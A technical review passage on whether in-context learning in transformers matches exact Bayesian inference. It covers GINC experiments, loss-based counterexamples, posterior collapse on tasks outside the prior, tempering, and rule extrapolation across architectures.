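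Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, allow for imperfect pretraining and replace the infinite prompt with a finite one. They prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the required accuracy, but they assume that pretraining can make the error in the next-token probabilities small after every string. A low average loss doesn't ensure this, and the error could be large after a prompt full of improbable joins.

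Wies and colleagues otherwise treat joins much as Xie and colleagues do. They assume that, under each task, the text before a newline is nearly independent of the text after it, and that every token has a probability above some floor in every context. Both groups need such a floor to rule out impossible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor must be below 1/50,000, so the assumptions of Wies and colleagues allow each inserted newline to multiply C by 50,000 or more.

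### Experiments with GINC

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning) to test whether trained networks share the properties they had proved for p. It has five tasks with equal prior probability, each a hidden Markov model. A hidden state combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as a nationality, and the tasks differ in which properties tend to follow which. The training set contains 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens. The prompts contain up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each.

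The joins between examples in these prompts are improbable in several ways. In training documents, the entity stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9, whereas the prompts draw a new entity for each example. One of the ten properties produces the delimiter, so it fills about one position in ten in training documents, but it follows every example in a prompt. This alone makes the prompt about ten times less probable in training than in use for each example, so with 64 examples C is of the order of 10⁶⁴ or more.

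Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers and an LSTM, an older, recurrent network. These networks learned in context even though the Cε bound guarantees nothing here. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Validation loss per token | In-context accuracy (95% interval) |
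|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same validation loss. This comparison is weak because the two intervals overlap and the difference disappears with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. The LSTM provides better evidence, since it was the best in-context learner although it ranked third by pretraining loss. Its loss was slightly higher than that of the two larger transformers, but its accuracy was more than ten percentage points better, with no overlap between the intervals. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models.

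However, small differences in loss per token can add up to large ones over a whole document. A GINC validation document has 1,024 tokens, so a gap of 0.02 nats per token comes to about 20 nats. These networks may have been much further from the exact posterior predictive than the ε of 0.01 used above.

Two variations of the training data support the idea that in-context learning depends on inferring a hidden task. When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on a single task, extra examples in the prompt didn't improve its accuracy. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions. That training included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, so having seen the pairs is not enough for in-context learning.

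The joins between examples do seem to lower accuracy. In a version of GINC with 12 tasks and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure interferes with prediction when there are only a few examples. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points across different orderings of the same four examples.

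Xie and colleagues also tested a transformer on prompts from five tasks outside the training mixture, and in-context learning failed. Every transition in GINC has positive probability, so the posterior predictive exists even for these prompts, but it averages over the five training tasks, none of which generated them. The researchers scored the network's answers against the new tasks and did not compare them with the posterior predictive, so the low accuracy is compatible with the network either following Bayes' rule or departing from it.

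### Close to the mixture, but unable to learn in context

The GINC networks learned in context although the loss bound didn't guarantee that they would. Reizinger and colleagues prove that small excess loss alone can't guarantee it. They call a property **ε-non-identifiable** if some distribution p has it, some distribution q lacks it, and the divergence KL(p ‖ q) is at most ε. The property they consider is in-context learning as Xie and colleagues define it, which means that, with enough examples, the most probable answer is the right one.

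Their Proposition 3.1 starts from a mixture p that satisfies Xie and colleagues' theorem. For every ε > 0, there is a number of examples n₁ such that, for every n ≥ n₁, some distribution q_n within ε of p has a wrong answer as its most probable answer after n examples.

The proof constructs q_n directly. It copies p everywhere except in the final answer after a prompt with n regularly spaced examples. There, let a₁ be the probability of the best answer under p and a₂ that of the runner-up. The new distribution replaces them with

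(a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 for the best answer, and

(a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2 for the runner-up,

where δ is a tiny positive number. If p gives the right answer 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, for example, q_n gives the right answer just under 0.45 and the runner-up just over 0.45. The runner-up is now the most probable answer, so q_n gets the question wrong.

This change costs little at each prompt where it occurs. With 0.6 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.05 nats, and for any a₁ and a₂ it is at most about log 2, or 0.69 nats, when δ is tiny. It costs almost nothing overall, because the affected prompts are so rare. Each of them needs a delimiter at n prescribed positions. If the probability of a delimiter at any position is never above some number d smaller than 1, such prompts have a total probability of at most dⁿ, and

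KL(p ‖ q_n) ≤ 0.69 × dⁿ, approximately.

With d = 0.1, six examples are enough to bring this below one in a million, and ten examples bring it below 10⁻¹⁰.

The published proof takes its limit on delimiters from Xie and colleagues' assumption about the wrong tasks. It leaves out the right task because a single task in a continuous family has zero prior probability. With five tasks, as in GINC, the right one has a prior of 1/5 and can't be left out. The argument still works, though, because Xie and colleagues also assume that every hidden state can follow every other under the right task. A delimiter is therefore never certain under that task either.

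The proposition gives a different model q_n for each number of examples n, altered only at that n. If we instead make the same change after every prompt with n₁ *or more* examples, we get a single model that gives the wrong answer however many further examples it receives. The increases in loss form a geometric series with a sum of at most about 0.69 × d^n₁ / (1 − d), which is less than 10⁻¹⁰ nats for d = 0.1 and n₁ = 10. The model's loss is therefore almost exactly the same as p's.

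The theorem of Xie and colleagues concerns p itself, so none of this contradicts it. The altered model violates the assumption of Wies and colleagues that the error is small after every string. In the example with 0.6 and 0.3, its error after the altered prompts stays at about 0.15 even as its overall divergence from p tends to zero.

### Would training ever produce such a model?

An obvious reply is that Reizinger and colleagues built their counterexample by hand. A network that behaved like it would have to answer normally after a few examples, detect when the number of examples reached n₁, and switch to the second-best answer from then on. Nothing in the training data rewards this behaviour. Prompts with one or two examples are far more common than prompts with ten, so the loss constrains the network's behaviour on them much more tightly. A network that applies the same computation to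 every example, regardless of position, would carry its good behaviour over from short prompts to long ones.

Reizinger and colleagues largely accept this, but note that in practice even small transformers with imperfect loss learn in context. They attribute the ability to inductive bias, meaning that training tends to select models that have it from the many with nearly optimal loss. The GINC results are consistent with that explanation, since accuracy rose with the number of examples.

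The reply makes the counterexample implausible as a description of real networks, but accepting it means giving up the claim that in-context learning follows from low loss. The reply relies on a property of networks and optimizers that is not part of Bayes' rule, and the gap between the LSTM and the transformers suggests that this property varies between architectures. A network could also fail in less contrived ways, such as giving too much weight to its most recent example or losing track of the task after many joins, with little effect on its pretraining loss.

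Reizinger and colleagues propose measuring the strength of the bias towards in-context learning by training a transformer not to learn in context and counting how many adversarial examples this takes, relative to the size of the original training set. They also propose training a second transformer to imitate the first, to see whether the ability comes back by itself.

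## Tasks outside the prior: what exact Bayesian inference predicts

When a model trained on coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3 is prompted with tosses of a fair coin, exact Bayesian inference still gives a posterior predictive for the model to match. But Bayes' rule can only move weight between the two training coins, however strongly the tosses suggest a different bias.

### The posterior settles on the nearest task

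Suppose the tokens x₁, x₂, … of a prompt s come independently from a distribution Q that matches no task. For any two tasks θ and θ′, Bayes' rule gives

log [π(θ | s) / π(θ′ | s)] = log [π(θ) / π(θ′)] + Σ_i log [p(x_i | θ) / p(x_i | θ′)]

Each new token adds one term to the sum. Averaged over tokens from Q, that term is

KL(Q ‖ p_θ′) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ)

The log odds in favour of the task with the smaller divergence from Q therefore grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. If the prior contains finitely many tasks and one of them is nearer to Q than all the others, that task's posterior probability tends to 1. Robert Berk proved a general form of this result in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended it to infinite-dimensional families of distributions in 2006.

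When the prior includes the true process, the nearest task is that process itself, at a divergence of zero, and the result describes ordinary learning. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on a wrong task as the prompt gets longer.

In an example from Müller and colleagues, the prior gives equal probability to two coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.6, but the prompt comes from a fair coin. The fair coin's divergence is 0.087 nats per toss from the 0.3 coin and 0.020 from the 0.6 coin, so each toss adds an average of 0.067 nats to the log odds in favour of the 0.6 coin. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 and the predicted probability of heads is 0.600.

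Individual prompts vary widely around this average, because each head adds 0.69 nats and each tail subtracts 0.56. About one in seven sequences of 100 fair tosses has 44 heads or fewer, and the posterior then favours the 0.3 coin. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior favours that coin in fewer than one in 2,000 cases.

Short prompts give better predictions than long ones here. With no tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 0.45, and the expected log loss is 0.005 nats per toss higher than if the coin were known to be fair. After a few tosses the average prediction is close to 1/2, but it then moves towards 0.6, where the extra loss is 0.020 nats per toss. The coins in the prior are enough for a perfect prediction, since weights of 2/3 on the 0.6 coin and 1/3 on the 0.3 coin would give exactly 1/2, but the posterior does not stay at those weights as the number of tosses grows.

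Müller and colleagues describe misspecified Bayesian models as becoming "exponentially worse" with more data. The odds do, but the loss per toss levels off at 0.020 nats. The total extra loss relative to the better of the two coins is still at most log 2. Misspecification adds the gap in loss between that coin and the truth, about 20 nats over 1,000 tosses.

### Two tasks at the same distance

*A Research Question* states that the posterior will contract to the single task with the smallest divergence, but in its own example the 1/3 and 2/3 coins tie, at 0.059 nats from a fair coin. The average term in the log odds is therefore zero, and the posterior depends entirely on chance.

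With equal priors, the log odds in favour of the 2/3 coin are the number of heads minus the number of tails, multiplied by log 2. For a fair coin, this difference between heads and tails is a random walk that moves up or down by one with each toss. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so the posterior is usually confident although neither coin explains the data better. After 100 fair tosses, the odds are at least 16 to 1 for one coin or the other in about three cases out of four. After 10,000 tosses, this happens in about 98 cases out of 100.

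The walk keeps returning to zero, at ever longer intervals. Exact Bayesian predictions therefore spend long stretches near 1/3 or 2/3 and pass only briefly through 1/2 in between. A network that kept the two coins at equal weight would always predict 1/2, the correct probability for a fair coin, while exact inference in the long run loses about 0.059 nats on nearly every toss.

### Averages that match no task

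Until the nearest task dominates, the posterior predictive averages over several tasks and can look like none of them. Müller and colleagues demonstrated this by training transformers to predict a value y at a new point x from up to 100 example pairs, with x between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on y. Each training dataset came from one function in a large but finite set, so they could calculate the exact posterior predictive as a weighted sum and compare it with the network's output.

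In the first experiment, every training function was a single upward step, with varying position, starting height and size. Given points along a line, the network predicted a smooth curve, and so did the exact posterior. Steps at many positions are compatible with such points. As x increases, more of these steps have occurred, so their average rises gradually.

In the second, the training functions were sine waves of one frequency and amplitude with 101 different offsets. Points from a sine wave of another frequency led to an almost flat prediction, because the posterior was spread over many offsets and the peaks and troughs of those waves cancelled. With enough points, the posterior would settle on the offset that fits best, and the prediction would again be a sine wave of the training frequency.

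The third experiment mixed sine waves with straight lines of various slopes. When the points came from a sine wave with a slight slope, which belongs to neither class, the network predicted a sloped sine. Müller and colleagues note that earlier researchers thought transformers could not produce such combinations, and show that exact Bayesian averaging produces them too. With more training, the network matched the exact posterior more closely, though the gains shrank. For steeper slopes, the eight best networks all exaggerated the wave, which Müller and colleagues think is probably due to a bias in the architecture.

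These results don't guarantee that a Bayesian model will find whatever blend of its tasks fits the prompt. Müller and colleagues give a counterexample using a prior that contains both upward and downward steps. Suppose the true function is 0 on the first third of the interval, 0.5 on the middle third and 0 on the last. One training function steps from −0.5 up to 0.5 at the first boundary, and another steps from 0.5 down to −0.5 at the second. The average of these two functions equals the true function everywhere.

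The posterior nevertheless gives these two functions almost no weight. Each is wrong by 0.5, or five standard deviations of the noise, on both outer thirds, which lowers its log-likelihood by 8.3 nats per data point on average. A modest step from 0 to about 0.25 at the first boundary, or its mirror image, lowers it by only 2.1 nats per point. After ten evenly spread points, the odds in favour of either modest step over either of the two functions are about 10²⁷ to 1. The resulting prediction is much too flat, and more data doesn't help. Müller and colleagues found this flatness in both the exact posterior and the network.

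This is because Bayes' rule scores each task by how well it alone explains the entire prompt. The rule assumes that one task generated all the data, so it never scores the average prediction of a group of tasks. That average can fit well by chance while the posterior is still broad, but nothing in the calculation preserves the fit.

A much more flexible prior can fail in a similar way. Müller and colleagues took a Gaussian process that strongly favours smooth functions and gave it between 10 and 400 points from a step function. With few points, its 95 percent interval mostly covered the step, but as the number of points grew, the posterior concentrated on a curve that was too smooth.

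In one of these tests, Müller and colleagues supplied more points from a sloped sine. The exact posterior predictive moved to a wrong function, as the concentration result implies, but the trained network continued to predict a sloped sine. The prompts were no longer than those in training. Müller and colleagues correctly count this as an approximation error, although it left the network closer to the function that had generated the data.

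### A transformer on relabelled sequences

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how far exact Bayesian calculations predict a transformer's losses on tasks outside the prior. They trained small transformers on six kinds of synthetic source, with new parameters for every sequence:

- coins with an unknown bias
- "product" sources, in which each token stands for a pair of values and the code linking tokens to pairs is fixed
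- product sources whose code changes from sequence to sequence
- 64-symbol Markov chains (sources in which the next symbol depends only on the current one) whose rows of transition probabilities share nothing except how concentrated they are
- 64-symbol chains whose rows also share a hidden preference for certain symbols
- an equal mixture of three of these families

They report *regret*, the expected extra log loss per token compared with a predictor that knows the sequence's parameters, in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). On familiar sources the networks came close to the exact posterior predictive, though they had to be larger and train longer when the sources had hidden structure. For product sources with a changing code, exact Bayes had a regret of 0.038 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with about 0.14 for two-layer transformers and 0.040 for eight-layer transformers.

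The main test outside the prior uses product sources with a fixed code. Each of the 64 labels stands for a pair (u, v), where u and v each take eight values and follow separate Markov chains. A predictor that uses this structure has to estimate two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table. Feder and Urbanke trained a two-layer transformer with about 544,000 parameters and two four-layer transformers with about 3.5 million, each on 6.4 million sequences.

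They then generated sequences from the same kind of source but shuffled the 64 labels at random, keeping the new labelling fixed throughout each sequence. Read with the old code, the two coordinates are no longer independent chains. Every task in the prior is a pair of independent chains, so the posterior can only concentrate on the pair nearest to the truth. With U and V for the current values and U′ and V′ for the next ones, the regret of exact Bayes approaches

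H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The first two terms are the uncertainty when each coordinate is predicted from its own current value. The last is the uncertainty when both are predicted from the full pair.

For sources with fairly concentrated transitions, this limit is 2.237 bits, averaged over the test sources. After 1,024 tokens, exact Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits, the two-layer transformer 2.309, and the four-layer transformers 2.300 and 2.305. Exact Bayes therefore approaches a loss of 5.3 bits per token, which is much closer to the 6 bits for guessing uniformly than to the 3.1 bits for knowing the source. For less concentrated transitions, the limit was 0.966 bits, and the regret was 1.039 for exact Bayes and 1.040 for the two-layer transformer.

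After 1,024 tokens, the divergence between the two-layer transformer's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones was below 0.005 bits. This shows closer agreement than similar average loss would, because two predictors can have the same average loss and still disagree about individual tokens. The agreement was worse in shorter prompts. After 32 tokens from the concentrated sources, the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.209 bits higher than that of exact Bayes, and the larger transformers' regret was about 0.06 bits higher.

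The comparison makes sense because the shuffled prompts still have positive probability under the training distribution. The transition tables in the prior have no zero entries, so the training sources could have produced any sequence of the 64 labels, and the posterior predictive is well defined at every step. But long shuffled prompts are extremely rare in training. The total regret of exact Bayes over a prompt is the average log ratio of the prompt's probability under the shuffled source to its probability in training, and this exceeds 2,000 bits after 1,024 tokens. The pretraining loss therefore guarantees nothing about the network's predictions on these prompts, and the network's agreement with exact Bayes comes from how it generalized.

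In a second test, either one coordinate or both switched to a new transition table after 256 tokens, with no signal to the predictor. No task in the prior changes over time, so exact Bayes keeps pooling data from before and after the switch. The table gives the regrets in bits after 1,024 tokens for the sources with concentrated transitions.

| Test source | Exact Bayes | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
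| Ordinary product source | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Shuffled labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| One new table after 256 tokens | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new tables after 256 tokens | 0.417 | 0.416 |

Feder and Urbanke prove that, for exact Bayes, two new tables must add exactly twice as much regret as one. They double the transformer's own extra regret after a single change to predict 0.345 bits, and they measure 0.350. This tests the doubling but not the size of the effect. As they acknowledge, any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show the same doubling. The close match between the two columns of the table is stronger evidence for Bayesian behaviour.

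Feder and Urbanke list the limits of their evidence: synthetic sources, at most 64 symbols, at most 26 million parameters, and only one training run for some of the baselines. They add that agreement in loss does not show that a network calculates a posterior. They also expect the correspondence to break down when pretraining data aren't fresh draws from a stable class of sources, which seriously limits how far it applies to web text. They extrapolate from these small networks when they suggest that a language model will continue to incur extra loss from a mismatch with its training data, however long the prompt.

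### Less collapse than Bayes' rule requires

Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, reached a different conclusion about prompts outside the training distribution. In their small-scale experiments, transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to collapse onto a single component of the training mixture. They compare this behaviour to tempered Bayesian inference and suggest that it may be an advantage under misspecification. (They also report that transformers can generalize where the posterior is undefined.)

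A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

π_α(θ | s) ∝ π(θ) p(s | θ)^α

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the prompt has no effect. In between, each token counts as a fraction α of an observation, so the prompt's contribution to the log odds is multiplied by α. The table shows how this affects the predicted probability of heads for Müller and colleagues' coins of 0.3 and 0.6 after n tosses, half of them heads.

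| Tosses n | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 10/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.455 | 0.498 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.498 |

A fixed α only delays the collapse. With α = 0.1, it takes ten times as many tosses. To prevent it, α has to fall as the prompt grows. It does so in the last column, where the total evidence never exceeds that of ten tosses. The nearly perfect prediction of 0.498 is a coincidence of these coins and the choice of ten tosses. With α = 30/n, the prediction would stay at about 0.56.

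Statisticians recommend tempering for a somewhat different purpose, which is to reach the nearest task reliably. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) summarizes work by Peter Grünwald and others showing that tempered posteriors may concentrate better around the best available approximation to the truth. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) cites simple examples in which the ordinary posterior converges badly, and argues that tempering is the more honest choice for someone who believes the model is misspecified. With the coins, the benefit comes from not reaching the nearest task, because a blend of both coins predicts better than the nearer one. So results showing that tempering helps a posterior concentrate are not evidence that a network gains from resisting collapse.

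### Why a network might temper its posterior

In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) found a setting where tempering follows from the architecture. Their transformers receive a list of counts, each drawn from a Poisson distribution with its own unknown rate, and have to estimate all the rates. The rates come from an unknown common distribution, which the network has to infer from the whole list.

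These transformers have no positional encoding or causal mask, and attention takes weighted averages, so the estimate for each count depends only on that count and on the proportions of the different values in the list. Repeating the list therefore leaves every estimate unchanged, although a Bayesian would treat the second copy as new evidence.

If such a network has learned the exact Bayesian estimates for lists of length n and then receives a longer list of length m, it responds to the proportions in the longer list as if they came from n counts. This multiplies the log-likelihood by n/m, which gives a tempered posterior with α = n/m. For a network trained on 512 counts and tested on 2,048, α would be 1/4.

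Cannella and colleagues tested this with networks trained on a small number of candidate distributions, for which they could calculate the tempered estimates. Across several training and test lengths, the network's output was closest to the tempered estimate with α near n/m. Their theory also explains why accuracy improves at first as lists get longer and then levels off. The proportions become more precise, but their weight in the network's output never exceeds that of n observations.

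This is the rule in the last column of the coin table. A network of this type, trained on exactly ten tosses of the 0.3 and 0.6 coins, would respond to a thousand fair tosses as if there had been ten. The argument concerns prompts longer than those in training, and it doesn't carry over directly to language models, which normally use a causal mask and some positional information. But it shows that a network can match Bayes' rule at the training length and depart from it systematically at other lengths.

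### Reconciling the results

In their own coin experiment, Feder and Urbanke got a result consistent with that of Ujváry and colleagues. They trained one transformer on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and tested it on a coin with bias 0.4. After 256 tosses, the network's regret was 0.130 bits, compared with 0.151 bits for exact Bayes. A second network, trained on biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1, matched exact Bayes on the same sequences to within about 0.00001 bits. This suggests that the first network departed from exact Bayes because the 0.4 coin was missing from its training.

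The difference in loss is about what results from predicting 0.21 instead of 0.20. To predict 0.21, a mixture of the two coins needs a weight of about 2 percent on the 0.8 coin, but after 102 ones in 256 tosses, exact Bayes gives that coin a probability below 10⁻³¹. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the network is nearly Bayesian if they measured its loss, or that Bayes' rule fails badly if they measured how far its implied posterior has collapsed.

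The coin network didn't always do better than exact Bayes. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through the sequence, the network's final regret was 0.598 bits, against 0.569 for exact Bayes. Feder and Urbanke also trained only one network for each prior, so the coin network's departures from exact Bayes may partly be specific to that training run.

Tempering with a fixed α doesn't fit both of Feder and Urbanke's experiments. In the coin test, a weight of 2 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.05, but the shuffled-label test rules out values that low. By the end of a prompt, each row of an 8 × 8 table has about 128 observations. If 40 of them have a particular value, a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the row gives that value a probability of 41/136, or 0.30. Tempering with α = 0.5 lowers this to 0.29, which would be hard to detect. With α = 0.1 it falls to 0.24, and the divergence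 would be well above the 0.005 bits that Feder and Urbanke observed. Tempering is therefore useful for describing particular results, but it isn't yet a general law of how transformers respond to new tasks.

The contrast more likely arises because different parts of the prompt are unfamiliar in the two tests. Feder and Urbanke propose that attention collects counts and later layers turn them into a forecast, though they haven't confirmed this mechanism inside the networks. With shuffled labels, the joint behaviour of the two coordinates is new, but the counts in each row separately are fairly similar to those in training. A network that applies its usual rule row by row will agree with exact Bayes. In the coin test, the count itself is new, because fewer than one training sequence in a trillion would have between 40 and 60 percent ones after 256 tosses. The network has to extend its forecasting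 rule to counts it has never seen, and nothing in the loss makes it do so correctly.

Architecture may account for some of the other departures. The transformers of Müller and colleagues also lack positional encoding, and in a separate test they failed to count repeated examples. Given only heads, they made the same prediction however many there were, whereas the exact posterior became steadily more confident. A network with this weakness could easily give too little weight to the evidence in a long prompt, which might be why it kept predicting a sloped sine after the exact posterior no longer did. Müller and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

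Some networks may not be averaging over their training tasks at all. The workshop paper *Transcending Bayesian Inference* hypothesizes that transformers learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the training mixture. For coins, such an algorithm might estimate the frequency of heads directly. After a balanced prompt, it would predict 1/2, but so would a posterior that gives equal weight to the 1/3 coin and the 2/3 coin.

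Sampling long continuations, as Aswadi and colleagues did, could help show whether a network treats a balanced prompt as equally good evidence for the two biased coins or infers a fair coin, which was never among its tasks. In the first case, each continuation should look like tosses of one of the biased coins, with about a third or two thirds heads. In the second, the continuations should stay close to half heads.

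## What fixes a model's behaviour where Bayes' rule is silent

A trained network gives some answer after every prompt, including prompts for which Bayes' rule gives no answer. A common explanation is that the architecture determines the answer in those cases. Transformers would then continue an impossible prompt differently from recurrent networks, because each design makes some patterns easier to compute than others. The term "inductive bias" can make this explanation look better supported than it is, because the term also covers influences unrelated to architecture.

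At least four things can affect a model's answer when the loss does not determine it. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute, and which of those it can compute with few layers or small weights. Initialization sets the random starting weights, and the optimizer influences which of the many low-loss solutions training reaches from them. The training data matter even though they contain no impossible prompts, because the network uses the same weights to answer possible and impossible prompts. If the architecture and training data alone determined the answer, retraining with new initial weights or a different optimizer would not change it.

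Sometimes the architecture fixes the answer completely. The transformers of Müller and colleagues have no positional encoding, so their predictions can't depend on the order of the examples. Suppose every training prompt lists its examples from the smallest input to the largest. The same examples in any other order then have probability zero, but the network must make the same prediction for them as for the sorted list. Müller and colleagues therefore note that the support of the training data is precise only up to such invariances. But most impossible prompts are not rearrangements of possible ones, and for these the architecture usually leaves many answers open.

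### Keeping one rule when the prompt breaks another

Artificial languages are useful here because anyone can check whether a prompt was possible. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules:

- the number of a's equals the number of b's
- no a comes after a b

The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, and nothing that follows can repair it, so no training string begins this way. But a model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding two b's. Reizinger and colleagues call this **rule extrapolation**.

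Their training set contained all 128 strings of up to 256 letters, and they tested the networks on all 256 prompts of eight letters. Only five of these prompts can begin a training string, because the a's must come first and make up at least half of the prompt. The other 251 have probability zero. Across 20 random seeds, five-layer transformers satisfied the counting rule after an average of 43.7 percent of these impossible prompts.

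Reizinger and colleagues compare this figure with zero, the score of a network before training. That baseline is too low, because 69 of the impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's, so a model that ends every string immediately scores 27.5 percent. A model that adds b's when there are too few and otherwise stops would succeed on 158 prompts, or 62.9 percent, without ever writing an a after a b, which no training string contains. The best of the 20 networks also scored 62.9 percent, which may be a coincidence, and the worst scored 33.9 percent. The average network was far from applying the counting rule to every prompt.

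Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more groups of networks with an extra loss term that rewarded particular completions of impossible prompts. The "oracle" networks learned completions that made the counts equal, and the "adversarial" networks learned completions that left one letter too many.

| Training | Validation loss | Counting rule satisfied (mean) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
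| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The three groups share one architecture and have nearly the same loss on ordinary strings. The architecture therefore allows both networks that always satisfy the counting rule after an impossible prompt and networks that never do. The average of 43.7 percent reflects which networks ordinary training tends to produce, and the range shows that these networks differ considerably between seeds.

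### Five architectures and six languages

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) asked whether this behaviour is specific to transformers. They compared five architectures on six languages, each defined by two rules, using prompts that break one rule but leave the other achievable. The architectures were the transformer, the LSTM, the xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM), Mamba (which replaces attention with a running summary of the text) and a linear model, which failed to learn the languages at all. The table shows how often the other four satisfied the remaining rule after impossible prompts, averaged over five seeds. Chance is the score of a model that picks every token with equal probability.

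| Language | Remaining rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal counts | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets nested | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
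| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in order | Equal counts | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Paired round and square brackets | Square brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

Architecture clearly affects behaviour. The transformer beats the LSTM by 28 percentage points on a's followed by equally many b's, but trails it by 93 points on b's followed by an even number of a's. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that no architecture is best overall. They suspect the transformer does badly on the first two languages tested because it is poor at detecting whether a count is even.

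For those two languages, though, the low scores are weak evidence about extrapolation, because the transformers also failed on *possible* prompts, and a network can't extrapolate a rule it hasn't learned. On possible prompts, the transformers produced an even number of a's only 39 percent of the time in the first language and 16 percent in the second. Their test loss was still close to the LSTMs'. In the first language, for example, whether the count is even matters only when the string is about to end, so a network can fit most of the tokens without learning the rule.

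The two languages with equal counts allow a fairer comparison, because all four architectures satisfied both rules after every possible prompt. In these languages, the transformer extrapolated best but predicted ordinary strings worst. With 128 equally likely strings, the minimum loss is log 128, or 4.85 nats, per string, which averages 0.019 nats over the 257 positions of a padded string. The LSTM, the xLSTM and Mamba all reached this minimum, while the transformer stayed at 0.022 nats per position, about 0.8 nats per string above it.

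It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to architecture. The networks also differed in size and in dropout, the random switching off of units during training, which was set to 0.4 for the LSTM and 0.1 for the transformer. On a's followed by equally many b's, the standard deviation of the scores between seeds was 16 points for the transformer, 21 for the LSTM and 25 for the xLSTM. Mészáros and colleagues also report the highest accuracies rather than the final ones, which favours networks whose behaviour fluctuates. The transformers of Reizinger and colleagues, which had five layers instead of seven, averaged 22 points lower on the same prompts, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the transformer and the LSTM.

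Mészáros and colleagues varied the optimizer and the learning rate, and found that with the best settings for each architecture, the LSTM still led on the first two languages and the transformer on the other three that they retested. Larger transformers did no better on the first two. But the ranking changed with the method of generating text. In the main results, a network always writes its most probable token. When the networks instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best. So the data don't support a simple ranking of architectures, even for a fixed set of trained networks.

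Mészáros and colleagues also followed individual networks through training on strings of a's and b's. The transformer first gave high probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this to strings with equal counts. They see this as a bias towards simplicity, since the ordering rule is easier to follow than the counting rule. An untrained Mamba network already gave its largest share of probability to strings in the right order. It hadn't seen any data, so this preference must have come from the architecture and the initial weights.

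### Generalizing without a posterior

Satisfying the counting rule without the ordering rule is compositional generalization, in which a model combines familiar rules or parts in ways its training data did not. Ujváry and colleagues report from small-scale experiments that transformers can generalize this way even when the Bayesian posterior is undefined, and *Transcending Bayesian Inference* reports the same. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that language models can show rational-looking behaviour that no form of generalized Bayesian inference explains "using only the training data".

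The last few words of that conclusion are essential, because a Bayesian can easily reproduce rule extrapolation with additional assumptions. For example, a Bayesian could assume that the prompt "abaa" is a corrupted piece of a training string but that everything after it is correct.

One Bayesian approach is to assume that letters are occasionally misread. As the error rate goes to zero, all the probability goes to the explanation with the fewest errors, that the prompt was really "aaaa". The complete string should then have n a's and n b's for some n of at least 4. But one a in the prompt appears as a b, so the written string has n − 1 a's and n + 1 b's, which breaks the counting rule for every n.

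Another Bayesian assumes that letters are occasionally out of order. The prompt "abaa" must then be a reordering of "aaab", which continues with two more b's. Adding these to the prompt gives "abaabb", which has equal numbers of a's and b's. This argument works for any impossible prompt that doesn't have more b's than a's. If there are more b's, reordering alone can't turn the prompt into the beginning of a training string.

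The training strings favour neither assumption, as with the error rates for "ab". If a network outputs "bb" after "abaa", the explanation has to come from the network and its training.

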